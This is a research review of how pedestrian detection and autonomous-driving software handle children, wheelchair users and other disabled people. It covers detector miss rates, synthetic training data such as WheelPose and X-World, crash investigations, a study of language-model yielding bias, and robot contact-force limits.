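These figures include only detections in which the program's confidence was at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One detector, F2DNet, missed 4% of pedestrians with no confidence cutoff and 40% with a cutoff of 0.75, so miss rates from different studies aren't comparable, even when the detectors have the same name.

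Detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with a bent elbow, even though three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows. If the training images had a similar mix, a shortage of straight-elbowed examples can't explain the difference. A bent elbow may make a person's outline more distinctive, especially when they are holding a phone or a bag.

The result for parallel legs may not apply to people with an atypical gait. Someone who takes short steps with stiff knees will have nearly parallel legs in more of a car's images than a typical walker will, but parallel legs in this study mostly mean that a person is standing still. People who stand still may differ in other ways, for example by waiting in groups or beside street furniture. The researchers had only single images, so they couldn't measure speed, rhythm or limping.

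Even if the gap did carry over, the effect might be small. Suppose a typical walker's legs look parallel in 10% of images and those of a person with a stiff, short-stepped gait in 30%. The second person's miss rate would be higher by 0.2 × 6.8, or about 1.4 points, much less than the gap for children. This estimate covers only one feature of the gait and ignores any effect on predictions of where the person will go next. A developer could test gait directly by giving the same simulated character a typical walk and then a recorded Parkinson's walk, and comparing how often the detector misses it at the same distances.

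Khoshkdahan and colleagues' findings on hidden joints may be more relevant to wheelchair users. A wheelchair or walking frame can hide part of the legs, and the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose. In these street images, though, a hidden ankle often belonged to someone standing behind a parked car, which would usually hide much more of the body than a walking frame does.

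### Do detectors miss people because they look small?

The main alternative explanation for the gaps is that children and seated people take up fewer pixels. In a simple camera, a person's height in the image is

h = fH / d

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance, and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-meter adult 20 meters away is 85 pixels tall. A 1.2-meter child at the same distance is 60 pixels tall, and an adult seated in a wheelchair, at about 1.3 meters, is 65. Detectors generally do worse on smaller boxes, so they might miss these people more often even if the training data had included everyone equally.

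A car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult, so a child whom the detector misses at 20 meters is at risk whatever the reason. The remedy does depend on the reason, since sharper cameras should help if the cause is size, but developers need different training data if the detector misses bodies unlike those in its training data.

Li and colleagues favor the size explanation for children. They found that children tended to have small boxes, and so did the people the detectors missed. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, because they didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same height.

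Brandão tried to separate age from size by using only people who were near the camera and mostly visible. This removes the smallest figures, but the remaining adults are still taller than the remaining children. The cutoff also tends to hide part of the problem. With the camera described above and a 50-pixel minimum, the test includes adults up to 34 meters away but 1.2-meter children only up to 24 meters. The children are therefore closer on average, and the gap at equal distances could be larger than the gaps that Brandão and Li et al. measured.

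The study that comes closest to matching people by size is a simulation. Pathiraja and colleagues ran the detector DETR on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Each run used about 1,000 images in which every pedestrian was the same character, and they repeated this for ten characters and several levels of fog. Their "body size" comparison is between children and adults, so it doesn't show whether detectors miss very large people. DETR did worse on the children than on the adults, and the difference shrank as the fog thickened and performance fell for everyone.

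They then sorted people into near, middle and far groups, using the area of the box as a stand-in for distance. The difference between children and adults disappeared for the nearest pedestrians, who fill more of the image, which supports the size explanation. However, the comparison used DETR's average confidence for the people it detected, which leaves out everyone it missed. It also covered only one detector and three characters of each size.

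Size doesn't explain all of the detectors' errors, since posture affects detection even when a person is large in the image. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on people whose boxes were more than 110 pixels tall, the gap for parallel legs changed by only 0.1 points, and no other posture gap changed by more than about 1.4. Brandão points out that children run, play and bend down more than adults do, so posture could also account for part of the gap between children and adults.

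Size alone doesn't seem to explain why the detector misses wheelchair users more often. In DiverSim, the average precision of YOLOv5s was 31 for large boxes, 25 for medium ones and 6 for small ones. The largest drop was for small boxes, which the comparison of mobility aids excluded. A seated person is only about a quarter shorter than a standing one, so height alone seems unlikely to raise misses from 29 to 49 per hundred. Posture, the chair hiding the legs, a shortage of wheelchair users in the training photographs and an unrealistic simulated chair could all contribute, but this test can't separate their effects.

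Another team could answer much of the question about children without new images, because Li and colleagues have released their labels and code. The team could compare detection rates for children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height, under the same lighting. If the gap vanished, apparent size would be enough to explain it. If detectors still missed far more of the children, the cause would have to be posture, proportions, surroundings or training data.

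### Groups without usable test data

Li and colleagues sorted people only into children and adults, so their results don't separate old people from other adults. They considered labeling disability and more precise ages, but concluded that nobody could do so consistently from images taken by a car. It would be just as hard to identify very large people in winter coats or anyone with a prosthetic leg under trousers. None of the driving studies above reports a miss rate for old people, very large people, people with limb differences or people with a diagnosed gait disorder.

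Random street images are also an inefficient way to find rare groups. To estimate a miss rate of about 25% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs

1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288

people from the group. At the nuScenes ratio of one wheelchair box to 400 adult boxes, a team would have to go through roughly 115,000 adults to collect 288 wheelchair users. If many of the boxes showed the same person, it would need more.

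Recruiting people is more practical, and it solves the labeling problem because participants can report their own age, weight, diagnosis and mobility aid. A team could film them crossing a closed street in front of a car's cameras, along with other participants who cross at the same distances and in the same light. The volunteers in Montreal did something similar, but this test would need people who actually belong to the groups being studied.

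## Do the missing bodies cause the errors, and does adding them help?

Detectors get better at finding wheelchair users when developers add wheelchair users to the training data. No experiment has cleanly measured how much of the original gap came from leaving them out. The two experiments that come closest, WheelPose (2024) and X-World (2021), both retrained detector designs from 2017, and their results conflict on whether synthetic people are useful without real photographs.

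### Changing only the people

To separate the effect of the training data from other possible causes, such as posture or the chair hiding the legs, a team could train the same detector twice, using the same real images but different synthetic pedestrians. In one version, every synthetic pedestrian would walk unaided, and in the other, some would use wheelchairs. The synthetic street scenes would otherwise be the same, with the same number of people, light, backgrounds and distances. The team would then test both versions on real images of wheelchair users and of people on foot. The results might look like this.

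| People missed per 100 | Trained without wheelchair users | Trained with wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 49 | 34 |
| People on foot | 29 | 28 |

The miss rates in the middle column are those Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues measured in simulation, and those in the right-hand column are invented. In this example, including wheelchair users prevents (49 − 34) − (29 − 28) = 14 misses per hundred, out of an original gap of 20 between wheelchair users and people on foot. Subtracting the change for people on foot removes the effect of anything that helped or hurt detection in general. The other six misses would need another explanation, such as the chair hiding the legs.

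The team would also have to report how many wheelchair users it added. If the gap closed only when wheelchair users made up half the crowd, they would be harder for the model to learn than other pedestrians, and including them in proportion to their numbers on the street wouldn't have been enough.

### From recorded movement to a seated figure

WheelPose is an extension of PeopleSansPeople, a generator of synthetic people from the game-engine company Unity. The generator, described in *PeopleSansPeople* (Erfanian Ebadi, Jhang and colleagues, 2021), has 28 scanned characters of varying age and ethnicity, and 39 animations that range from walking to break-dancing. For each image, the software picks the characters, poses, clothes, lighting and camera angle at random. If the images vary enough, real photographs should fall within the range of variation the detector was trained on.

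Huang and colleagues put these characters in wheelchairs.

1. They chose 100 clips from HumanML3D, a library of recorded human movement, after removing clips in which the person traveled far or moved their legs a lot. They also wrote a description of each clip and gave it to Text2Motion, a program that generates movement from text, which produced 100 artificial counterparts.
2. They fixed the figure's legs to the chair and turned the hips upward by 35 degrees, so that the feet didn't sink into the footplates.
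3. They added small leg movements. About every quarter of a clip, the software picks a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees for each rotation of each leg joint, and the joint moves steadily from one angle to the next.
4. They applied the movements either to the 28 original characters or to 8,750 more varied figures aged 10 and over. Every figure sat in the same model of wheelchair, scaled to fit.
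5. They rendered 70,000 labeled images for each version of the dataset, which took about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

The arms and trunk still move as the original performer's did. Someone with working trunk muscles can lean and reach in ways that some wheelchair users can't, so the researchers asked 13 people who use wheelchairs every day to rate all 200 movements. They watched a moving skeleton from four angles and rated from 1 to 7 how easily they could make each movement and how often they made it. They also reported whether they knew of other wheelchair users who made it.

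The recorded movements averaged 4.7 for ease and 4.1 for frequency, and the generated ones averaged 5.0 and 4.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that the movements are realistic, but these scores are only modest support because they are not far above the middle of the scale. The questions also don't capture differences in technique. One rater without working abdominal muscles described getting upright by propping his elbows on his knees, which a clip of someone sitting up wouldn't show. Other raters listed common activities they hadn't seen in the clips, including typing and putting on trousers.

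All 13 raters had spinal cord injuries, so the ratings don't cover people who use wheelchairs for other reasons, such as muscular dystrophy. Even within this group, two people with some of the injuries highest on the spinal cord rated more movements as difficult. An average score can therefore hide that a movement is easy for one person and impossible for another.

The wheelchair users' ratings had a small effect on the trained program. Removing the 10% of generated movements with the lowest ratings raised the program's score for locating body joints from 64.83 to 65.53. Removing a random 10% raised it to 65.19, so using the ratings added about a third of a point. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

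### What happened on real photographs

For the test, the researchers collected 2,464 frames from 84 YouTube videos of wheelchair users. More than a quarter show sports, and others show people talking, dancing or doing chores. The 16 activities they searched for didn't include crossing a street.

They fine-tuned copies of a standard program on different synthetic datasets. The program draws a box around each person and marks 17 points on the body, such as the knees and wrists. Both scores in the table are average precision, averaged over matching rules from loose to strict.

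| Further training | Box score | Body-joint score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.19 | 63.11 |
| Able-bodied synthetic people | 31.03 | 53.26 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, same characters and backgrounds | 68.68 | 65.18 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, artificial home interiors | 69.75 | 66.60 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, more varied characters | 68.53 | 68.04 |

Training on synthetic able-bodied people made the program worse at both tasks, while training on synthetic wheelchair users nearly doubled its bounding-box score. Not just any large set of synthetic people would therefore have produced the gain.

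The fairest comparison is between able-bodied people and wheelchair users made from the same 28 characters and placed in front of the same backgrounds, with about 65,000 training images containing people in each case. The box scores differ by 38 points and the joint scores by 12. The able-bodied figures also used different animations and came from an older version of the software. Details like these can affect the score, but probably not by that much. Among the wheelchair datasets, the choice of background changed the box score by about five points at most.

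Greater variety among the characters hardly mattered for detection. Replacing the 28 characters with 8,750 figures of different builds, ages and clothing lowered the box score by 0.15 points, but raised the joint score by 2.86. On this evidence, including people in wheelchairs in the training images matters more for detection than varying who those people are. The test doesn't show whether that holds for unusual bodies, because the results for the photographs aren't broken down by build or age.

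### Better detection or better-fitting boxes?

The box score measures both finding a person and drawing an accurate box around them. Huang and colleagues also report results under a loose rule, which requires 50% overlap with the correct box, and a strict rule, which requires 75%. The right-hand column shows results for their best mix of characters, backgrounds and movements.

| Overlap required | No further training | Able-bodied synthetic people | Synthetic wheelchair users |
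|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.49 | 63.64 | 90.77 |
| 75% | 28.50 | 25.08 | 82.75 |

The original program did fairly well under the loose rule, so it was already finding many of the wheelchair users. Training on synthetic wheelchair users added 19 points under that rule and 54 under the strict one, so most of the 54-point gain came from boxes that fit better. The 19-point gain better indicates whether a car would detect a person.

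Some of the difference may come from labeling conventions. The original program learned from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs whose labels treat carried objects as separate from the person, as Zhang and colleagues note. So it may leave the wheelchair out of the box. Suppose a seated person measures 60 by 120 pixels, and the person and chair together measure 100 by 130. If the correct box includes the chair, a perfect box around the person alone overlaps it by 7,200 / 13,000, or 55%. The program passes the loose rule but fails the strict one, even though it has found the whole person.

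The researchers don't specify whether labelers should include the chair in the box. But in their example images, the original program cuts off parts of the person's body, so differences over whether to include the chair can't explain all of the poor fits.

Bystanders could also have affected the scores. In *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count about 2,600 labeled people in the WheelPose photographs, roughly one per image. That is surprisingly few for a collection that includes basketball, rugby and shopping. If the labelers skipped people in the background, a program lost points whenever it correctly found one of them. Training only on wheelchair users might then have raised the score partly by teaching the program to ignore everyone else.

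A team could check these explanations without retraining the programs. It could label every person in the photographs, draw one set of boxes that includes the chairs and another that leaves them out, and score the same programs again.

Other work confirms that labels can change results when the people stay the same. *PSP-HDRI+* (Erfanian Ebadi, Dhakad and colleagues, 2022) removed the labels from synthetic people who were so small in the image that COCO's human labelers would probably have skipped them. That alone raised the body-joint score on real photographs from 6.6 to 9.0. The problem also affects lidar. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (November 2026) used simulated copies of real intersections in which the boxes around vehicles were smaller than human labelers would have drawn them, so it rescaled several types of box before training.

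### Effects on everyone else

A simpler explanation for the fall from 35.19 to 31.03 is that fine-tuning on synthetic images made the program worse at real photographs in general. The fall could also suggest that the program learned the wrong things about wheelchair users from able-bodied examples. Huang and colleagues report no test on able-bodied people, so we can't tell whether the program's scores on them fell too.

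The scores probably would have fallen. When Erfanian Ebadi and colleagues trained a detector from scratch on PeopleSansPeople images alone, its best box score on COCO's photographs of people was 7.6, compared with 56.7 for a detector trained on real photographs. The score peaked with 49,000 synthetic images and fell to 6.0 with 490,000. WheelPose started from a program already trained on real photographs, so its scores should also fall, but by much less.

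The missing test also matters for the wheelchair results. A car has to detect everyone, and a program that gained 19 points on wheelchair users but lost 10 on people on foot could be more dangerous overall, because there are far more people on foot.

The fine-tuned program also made new mistakes. It drew a person in an empty wheelchair and mistook a grocery cart for a wheelchair. When a wheelchair user had no lower legs, it added them. Every wheelchair in its training data had held a person with two legs, so it had no examples of users without them. Two amputees the researchers interviewed wanted a model that matched their bodies. The false detections are easier to prevent, because developers can include empty chairs in the training data. *PMMA*, for example, has a separate category for people pushing an empty wheelchair.

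### Street scenes in X-World

Zhang and colleagues tested scenes closer to what a car would encounter. In the CARLA simulator, they made 28 models of wheelchairs and canes, attached them to pedestrians and adjusted how those pedestrians moved. They recorded 72,000 images in five towns, from cameras on a car and at sidewalk height. The images contain 224,951 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs and 25,575 use canes.

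The program Mask R-CNN outlines each person's pixels instead of drawing a box. After training on COCO, it scored 8.9 for wheelchair users in the simulated images and 30.2 for pedestrians without mobility aids. Fine-tuning on the simulated images raised the scores to 31.3 and 62.8.

The wheelchair score more than tripled but was still half as high as the score for other pedestrians, and the gap grew from 21 to 32 points. Training had also adapted the program to CARLA's graphics, which helped it with everyone. No version was trained on CARLA scenes without wheelchair users, so it's unclear how much of the wheelchair score's 22-point gain came from including them.

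A shortage of examples isn't the only difficulty. The simulated data had one wheelchair user for every 12 pedestrians, a far higher share than in real driving data, and the program still did much worse on wheelchair users. The chair and the seated posture seem to make a person harder to outline even when examples are plentiful.

The program also learned to recognize particular chairs. In a version of the test with more detailed categories, it scored 38.0 on wheelchair users when their chairs were types used in training, and 26.0 when the chairs were new. New weather made almost no difference. A developer who relies on a single wheelchair model, as WheelPose did and CARLA's own library does, may get good results in simulation that don't carry over to the variety of chairs on a real street.

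Zhang and colleagues built a test set of real images from 383 frames of online videos, mostly of busy streets. The frames show 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

| Training, after COCO | Pedestrians without aids | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Simulated images | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real images | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
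| Both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

The program performed far worse on real images after training on simulated images alone. Its score fell by three-quarters for wheelchair users and by four-fifths for pedestrians without aids, so the drop came from the simulation in general and not from how it depicted disability. Training on a small set of real images raised the wheelchair score by 5.7 points, and adding the simulated images raised it by another 2.1.

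The scores for the other two groups may have fallen after training on real images partly because the fine-tuned versions had to sort people into types as well as outline them. The original version only had to outline them. A fine-tuned version would lose points for labeling an ordinary pedestrian as a cane user, even if it outlined the person correctly.

The 2.1-point gain from simulation is too small to rely on. The test included at most 264 wheelchair users, and fewer if the researchers set some aside for training. When they repeated the experiment with a program first trained on German street scenes, simulation added only 0.6 points. Scores for cyclists and other riders were even less stable, falling by 8 points with simulated images in one version of the experiment and rising by 4 in the other.

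### Canes and bicycles

The program failed almost completely to outline canes. It scored below 1 out of 100 in simulation, despite the 25,575 examples, and at best 1.83 on real images. This is partly because small errors lower the score more for thin objects. If a cane is four pixels wide and the program's outline is two pixels too far to one side, the cane and outline share two pixels and together cover six, so the overlap is 33% and the cane counts as missed.

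Before any fine-tuning, detection scores on the real images were higher for cane users than for pedestrians without aids. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to videos in which the cane user is alone in the center of the picture. But a program that detects the person and misses the cane loses a clue that the person may be blind, and a sidewalk robot could run into the cane.

The program had a different problem with wheelchairs, which it confused with bicycles and other two-wheeled vehicles. The researchers had given two-wheelers their own category to see whether that would help the program tell them apart, but the confusion persisted on real images, where the program also mistook some cyclists for wheelchair users. The researchers show examples of these errors but don't count them. CARLA's developers hoped to prevent this kind of mistake when they added a wheelchair in 2025, but X-World is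 evidence that adding wheelchairs to a simulator doesn't eliminate it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Training on synthetic images alone greatly improved results in WheelPose but made them much worse in X-World. The fine-tuning method may be one reason. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step can change a program, started 800 times lower in WheelPose than in the original PeopleSansPeople experiments. Small changes let a program keep most of what it learned from real photographs. Even the images of able-bodied people lowered the WheelPose program's box score by only 4 points.

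The tests also differed in difficulty. Most people in the WheelPose photographs seem to be close to the camera and large in the frame, because the overall box score is almost identical to the score for large figures. X-World's photographs show crowded streets, and its program had to trace outlines and distinguish eight types of object. These conditions are more like the ones a car faces, so X-World's poor results are a better guide to what developers can expect if they train a driving system on simulation alone.

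WheelPose had no real photographs of wheelchair users in its training data, so it can't show whether adding synthetic images to such photographs helps. X-World made that comparison, but with too few real people for a precise answer.

### Experiments since 2024

The clearest recent result comes from Qi and colleagues, who used a Google image editor to change real photographs of people with prostheses or missing limbs. The editor extended close-ups to show more of the body, then changed the person's pose. Human reviewers rejected about 62% of the edited images, often because the prosthesis or body had become implausible, which left 9,558 for training.

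Adding these images to real photographs in training improved ViTPose-B, a program that marks the position of each joint and classifies it as biological, prosthetic or absent. Its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 63.3% on prosthetic joints and from 56.6% to 58.5% on absent joints, while it located joints about as precisely as before. The test images were all real, so the synthetic data added something useful that the real training data lacked. Part of the gain may have come from the new real people in the photographs that the researchers edited. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people are missed entirely, because another program draws a box around each person before ViTPose starts.

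Newer programs may have narrowed the gap for wheelchair users without any special training data. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) took several programs trained on COCO and tested them on wheelchair users in a laboratory, where versions of ViTPose did best. All the programs had the most trouble locating the knees, ankles and head, probably because other parts of the body or the chair hid these points from some angles. The lighting and viewpoints varied little, and the study did not run a matching test on people without wheelchairs, so the size of any remaining gap is unclear. *Human Pose Estimation in Trampoline Gymnastics* (April 2026) still counts wheelchair users among the people whom standard datasets cover poorly. It makes its own synthetic training data from recordings of real trampolinists, an approach that would also suit wheelchair users.

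Recent work on street scenes has mostly varied features other than body shape and mobility aids. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) generated new faces for synthetic pedestrians and found that mixing them with real images made camera-based detection more robust. Detection in 3D lidar data was sensitive to differences in geometry between simulated and real scenes. Lidar records shape, not skin or clothing, so body shape and mobility aids may matter more for lidar than for cameras, though the study didn't test either.

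*SidewalkBench* (2026) fine-tuned a sidewalk robot's steering program on simulated scenes in which pedestrians crossed the robot's path or gestured to it. The program then did better in simulation and in the real world. This is encouraging for synthetic training in general, but the scenes weren't specific to disability.

Even some of the newest synthetic pedestrians represent a narrow range of people. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* uses simulated intersections that came without pedestrians, so it adds its own, made from simple rounded shapes, between 1.6 and 1.9 meters tall and in mid-stride. These figures leave out nearly all children and everyone in a wheelchair. The only seated people are riding bicycles, scooters or motorcycles.

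Nobody appears to have added synthetic children, old people or people with mobility aids to a current detector's training data and then measured the change on real streets. For children, who have the best-documented gap, nobody seems to have done this even with an older detector.

### What synthetic people add to real images

Synthetic people help most when real images are scarce. Erfanian Ebadi and colleagues first trained detectors on synthetic people, on ImageNet (a large collection of ordinary photographs), or on nothing, and then trained them on different numbers of real photographs from COCO. The table gives the detectors' box scores on other real photographs.

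| Real photographs | Real only | ImageNet first | Synthetic people first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 641 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 42.6 |
| 6,411 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 49.0 |
| 32,057 | 52.2 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| 64,115 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 57.4 |

Training first on synthetic people tripled the score with 641 real photographs but added less than a point with 64,115. With 641 photographs, training first on ImageNet gave about half the benefit, so some of the gain came from having any earlier training.

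The smallest case is the most relevant to people with mobility aids. Those 641 photographs contain about 2,600 people, whereas nuScenes has only 503 wheelchair boxes. A developer with so few examples could expect synthetic wheelchair users to help considerably, but less as real examples were added. The comparison is imperfect because a detector trained on thousands of people on foot has already learned much of what it needs to recognize a seated person, so synthetic data has less to add.

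The order of training also matters. The PeopleSansPeople detectors were trained on synthetic people first and real photographs last, so the later training could correct errors learned from the synthetic images. WheelPose trained on real images first and synthetic ones last, and X-World combined its simulated and real images into one dataset. The PeopleSansPeople results suggest that training on synthetic wheelchair users first and real ones last would work best, but neither WheelPose nor X-World tried this.

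## What can go wrong after detection, and what harm has been recorded?

A driverless car can detect a disabled pedestrian and still hit them if it detects them late, mispredicts their movement or does not yield. Investigators have documented late and mistaken responses in serious crashes, but there appears to be no public record of a driverless car injuring someone because its software failed to recognize a disabled person. Crash records could easily miss such a case, since official US data have noted only about a third of the wheelchairs involved even in fatal crashes.

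### Half a second late

At 40 kilometers per hour, a car covers 11.1 meters every second, so if it detects a pedestrian half a second late, it travels about 5.6 meters farther before braking. Whether that matters depends on how much room the car has. Suppose someone comes into view 15 meters ahead, and the car starts braking 0.3 seconds after detecting them, then slows by 7 meters per second every second. If it detects them at once, it travels 3.3 meters before braking and 11.1² / (2 × 7) = 8.8 meters while braking, so it stops 2.9 meters short of them.

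| Delay in detection | Outcome | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 2.9 m short | None |
| 0.25 seconds | Stops 0.1 m short | None |
| 0.5 seconds | Hits the person at 22 km/h | 20% |
| 1 second | Hits the person at 39 km/h | 48% |

The last column uses the injury formula from the HABIT simulator, which does not include age or frailty. If the person had come into view 25 meters ahead, the car would have stopped in time in every row.

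A detector examines many images a second, so a single miss rarely delays detection for long. In the DiverSim test, the detector missed 49% of wheelchair users and 29% of people on foot. If it examined ten images a second and each miss were independent of the last, the probability of missing someone five times in a row, for half a second, would be 2.8% (0.49⁵) for a wheelchair user and 0.2% for a person on foot. Half-second delays would therefore be rare for both groups, but 14 times as likely for the wheelchair user, who is 1.7 times as likely to be missed in a single image.

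Real misses aren't independent, because a chair that hides someone's legs in one image usually hides them in the next. So long delays are probably more common than calculated here, and the ratio between the groups could be quite different. A study of video could measure the delays directly.

### The wrong forecast

After detecting an object, the software usually assigns it a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist, tracks its position and forecasts where it will go over the next few seconds. A wrong class can lead to a wrong forecast. Suppose a wheelchair user starts crossing a seven-meter road at 1 meter per second, and the software misclassifies them as a cyclist who will ride at 4 meters per second. It forecasts that the road will be clear in less than two seconds. After two seconds, the person still has five meters to go.

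A well-designed program also uses the speed it has measured, so it should correct most of this error after tracking the person for a moment. The correction fails if the program discards its measurements. That happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, including as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path.

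The software detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The crash shows that a car can detect someone in plenty of time and still fail to respond because they don't fit its categories. A person leaning on a walker hung with shopping bags might not fit them either. Herzberg wasn't using a mobility aid, though, so the crash doesn't show that disabled people are at higher risk.

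Even when software classifies a person correctly, it can forecast the wrong speed. Suppose a person crossing at 0.5 meters per second has two meters left before they are out of a car's lane, and the car is 20 meters away, traveling at 40 kilometers per hour. If the software assumes a typical speed of 1.4 meters per second, it forecasts that the person will clear the lane in 1.4 seconds, before the car arrives in 1.8 seconds. The person will actually still have 1.1 meters to go when the car arrives. The car needs 12.1 meters to stop, so the software has about 0.7 seconds to correct its forecast and start braking.

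That is long enough for a program that keeps updating its estimate of the person's speed, but not for one that keeps assuming an average speed. Irregular movement is harder to handle, because recent speed doesn't help much if the person stops halfway to rest or if Parkinson's disease makes their feet freeze. A car programmed to be cautious would allow for a wide range of speeds and wait until the person had left the lane.

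Human operators can also wrongly predict what a pedestrian will do. In August 2021, a self-driving Toyota bus in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo competitor with impaired vision, at a crossing. According to Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, the operator on board knew someone was there but expected the person to notice the bus and stop. The bus was moving at about walking speed, but Kitazono's injuries forced him to withdraw from the competition.

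### The wheelchair that moves backwards

Disability advocates often cite a test by Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto. Treviranus has a friend, called Adam in *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), who travels backwards in a wheelchair, pushing with his feet. Because of his cerebral palsy, this is the most efficient way for him to get around independently. He moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to look behind him and can seem to take an erratic path. At intersections, well-meaning strangers may grab the chair and push him back onto the sidewalk. Treviranus thought machines were unlikely to understand him any better.

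The test is poorly documented. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, describes a researcher testing a model on "visual captures" of a friend who moves this way. The model didn't recognize the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, which would have caused a collision. Moura presents this as anecdotal evidence and cites Treviranus's October 2018 Medium essay, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*. No technical report appears to identify the model, its sensors or the number of trials.

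Some details have changed in the retelling. Adam is a man, but the friend in Moura's account is a woman. The fund repeated the story to Congress in March 2023. Its testimony, as quoted in Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023), has "the AV's system" instead of "the system", which makes a test of an unnamed model sound like a test of an autonomous vehicle. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, mentions a friend who moves backwards as an example of someone cars must recognize, not as a test result.

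In a longer version of the story, later models that had learned from more wheelchair users chose with greater confidence to hit the friend, supposedly because they had learned that wheelchairs move forwards. This is plausible for a program that infers direction of travel from the way a person faces. If someone rolled backwards into the road at 1.8 meters per second, the program would predict that they were leaving it, and after two seconds its forecast would be off by 7.2 meters. Adding more wheelchair users who move forwards to the training data could strengthen the mistaken rule.

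A program that compares positions over time should find the true direction within a fraction of a second, and radar can measure it almost immediately. The story is a good reason to test cars with people who move in unusual ways, but it isn't evidence that a modern robotaxi would fail the test.

### Deciding whether to yield

Some researchers use general-purpose language models to help choose a car's actions, because these models may handle situations that nobody programmed the car for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's decision to stop depends on who is crossing.

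1. They chose 3,346 images from three driving datasets in which a nearby pedestrian was about to cross.
2. They used a model to describe each scene in up to five sentences. They then removed references to gender and dropped scenes whose descriptions implied that the car had to stop, which left 3,157.
3. They made copies of each description that differed only in an added detail about the pedestrian, such as "blind", "elderly" or "wheelchair user". There were 13 labels for disability, including "nondisabled" and "normal".
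4. They asked four language models whether the car should stop, and took the more probable answer.

All four models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as "paralysed". Qwen-3 stopped in only 10% of these scenes, compared with a median of about 70% across all its labels. It also stopped relatively rarely for people described as "nonspeaking" or as having ADHD, and most often when the description called the person able-bodied, normal or nondisabled, or left their disability status unclear. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of scenes for "paralysed" and in at least 99.6% for every other disability label. Mistral usually stopped, but less often for several groups defined by disability or age. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences were not statistically significant.

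The result for "paralysed" may partly reflect a contradiction in the scene, in which a paralyzed person walks into the road. A model might resolve this by treating the scene as if nobody were crossing. That can't explain why Qwen-3 stopped less often for people with ADHD, which doesn't affect whether someone can cross a road.

The models are also very different from the system in a working robotaxi. Three of them are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. They read about the pedestrian instead of receiving sensor data. A car's cameras can't show that someone has ADHD, but they can show a wheelchair or a white cane, which could then appear in a written description. The model that described the scenes mentioned gender 258 times without being prompted to.

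Yoldas and colleagues couldn't find photographs identical in everything but the pedestrian, so they tested models that take images as input differently. Each model predicted the person's characteristics and separately chose whether to stop. The researchers counted only images where the model had already classified the pedestrian as intending to cross and needing the car to stop. Even then, the models' median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30%. Models with outputs this inconsistent aren't fit to drive around anyone, so differences between groups are a secondary concern for them.

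The researchers suggest filtering out personal details before the model decides. That could prevent prejudice based on religion or skin tone without removing information a driver needs. Filtering out disability could backfire, because a car that detects a white cane or a walker can give the person more time.

### Robots that touch people

A robot that lifts people or works beside them can hurt them even if it detects them perfectly. Makers of industrial robots that share space with workers commonly use the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization has since incorporated into its main standard for industrial robots. The pressure limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which a machine pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain.

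The specification also provides a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit:

v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the highest force allowed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the robot's moving mass with the mass of the body part. For a brief impact on the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per meter and the mass of the body part is 40 kilograms. If the robot's moving mass is 20 kilograms, μ is (20 × 40) / (20 + 40), or 13.3 kilograms, and the robot may move at up to 0.49 meters per second.

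If someone's brittle ribs can tolerate only half the force, the safe speed also halves, to 0.24 meters per second. A robot that follows the standard values would not make this adjustment. Pain is also a poor guide for people who have lost sensation, such as some people with spinal cord injuries, because pressure can damage their skin without hurting. The limits may suit a factory, where most people are healthy working-age adults, but a care robot would mostly touch people unlike the volunteers.

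### Deaths among wheelchair users

The best statistics on harm concern human drivers. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated that 2.07 of every 100,000 wheelchair users died as pedestrians each year between 2006 and 2012. That was 36% higher than the rate for the whole population, which was 1.52.

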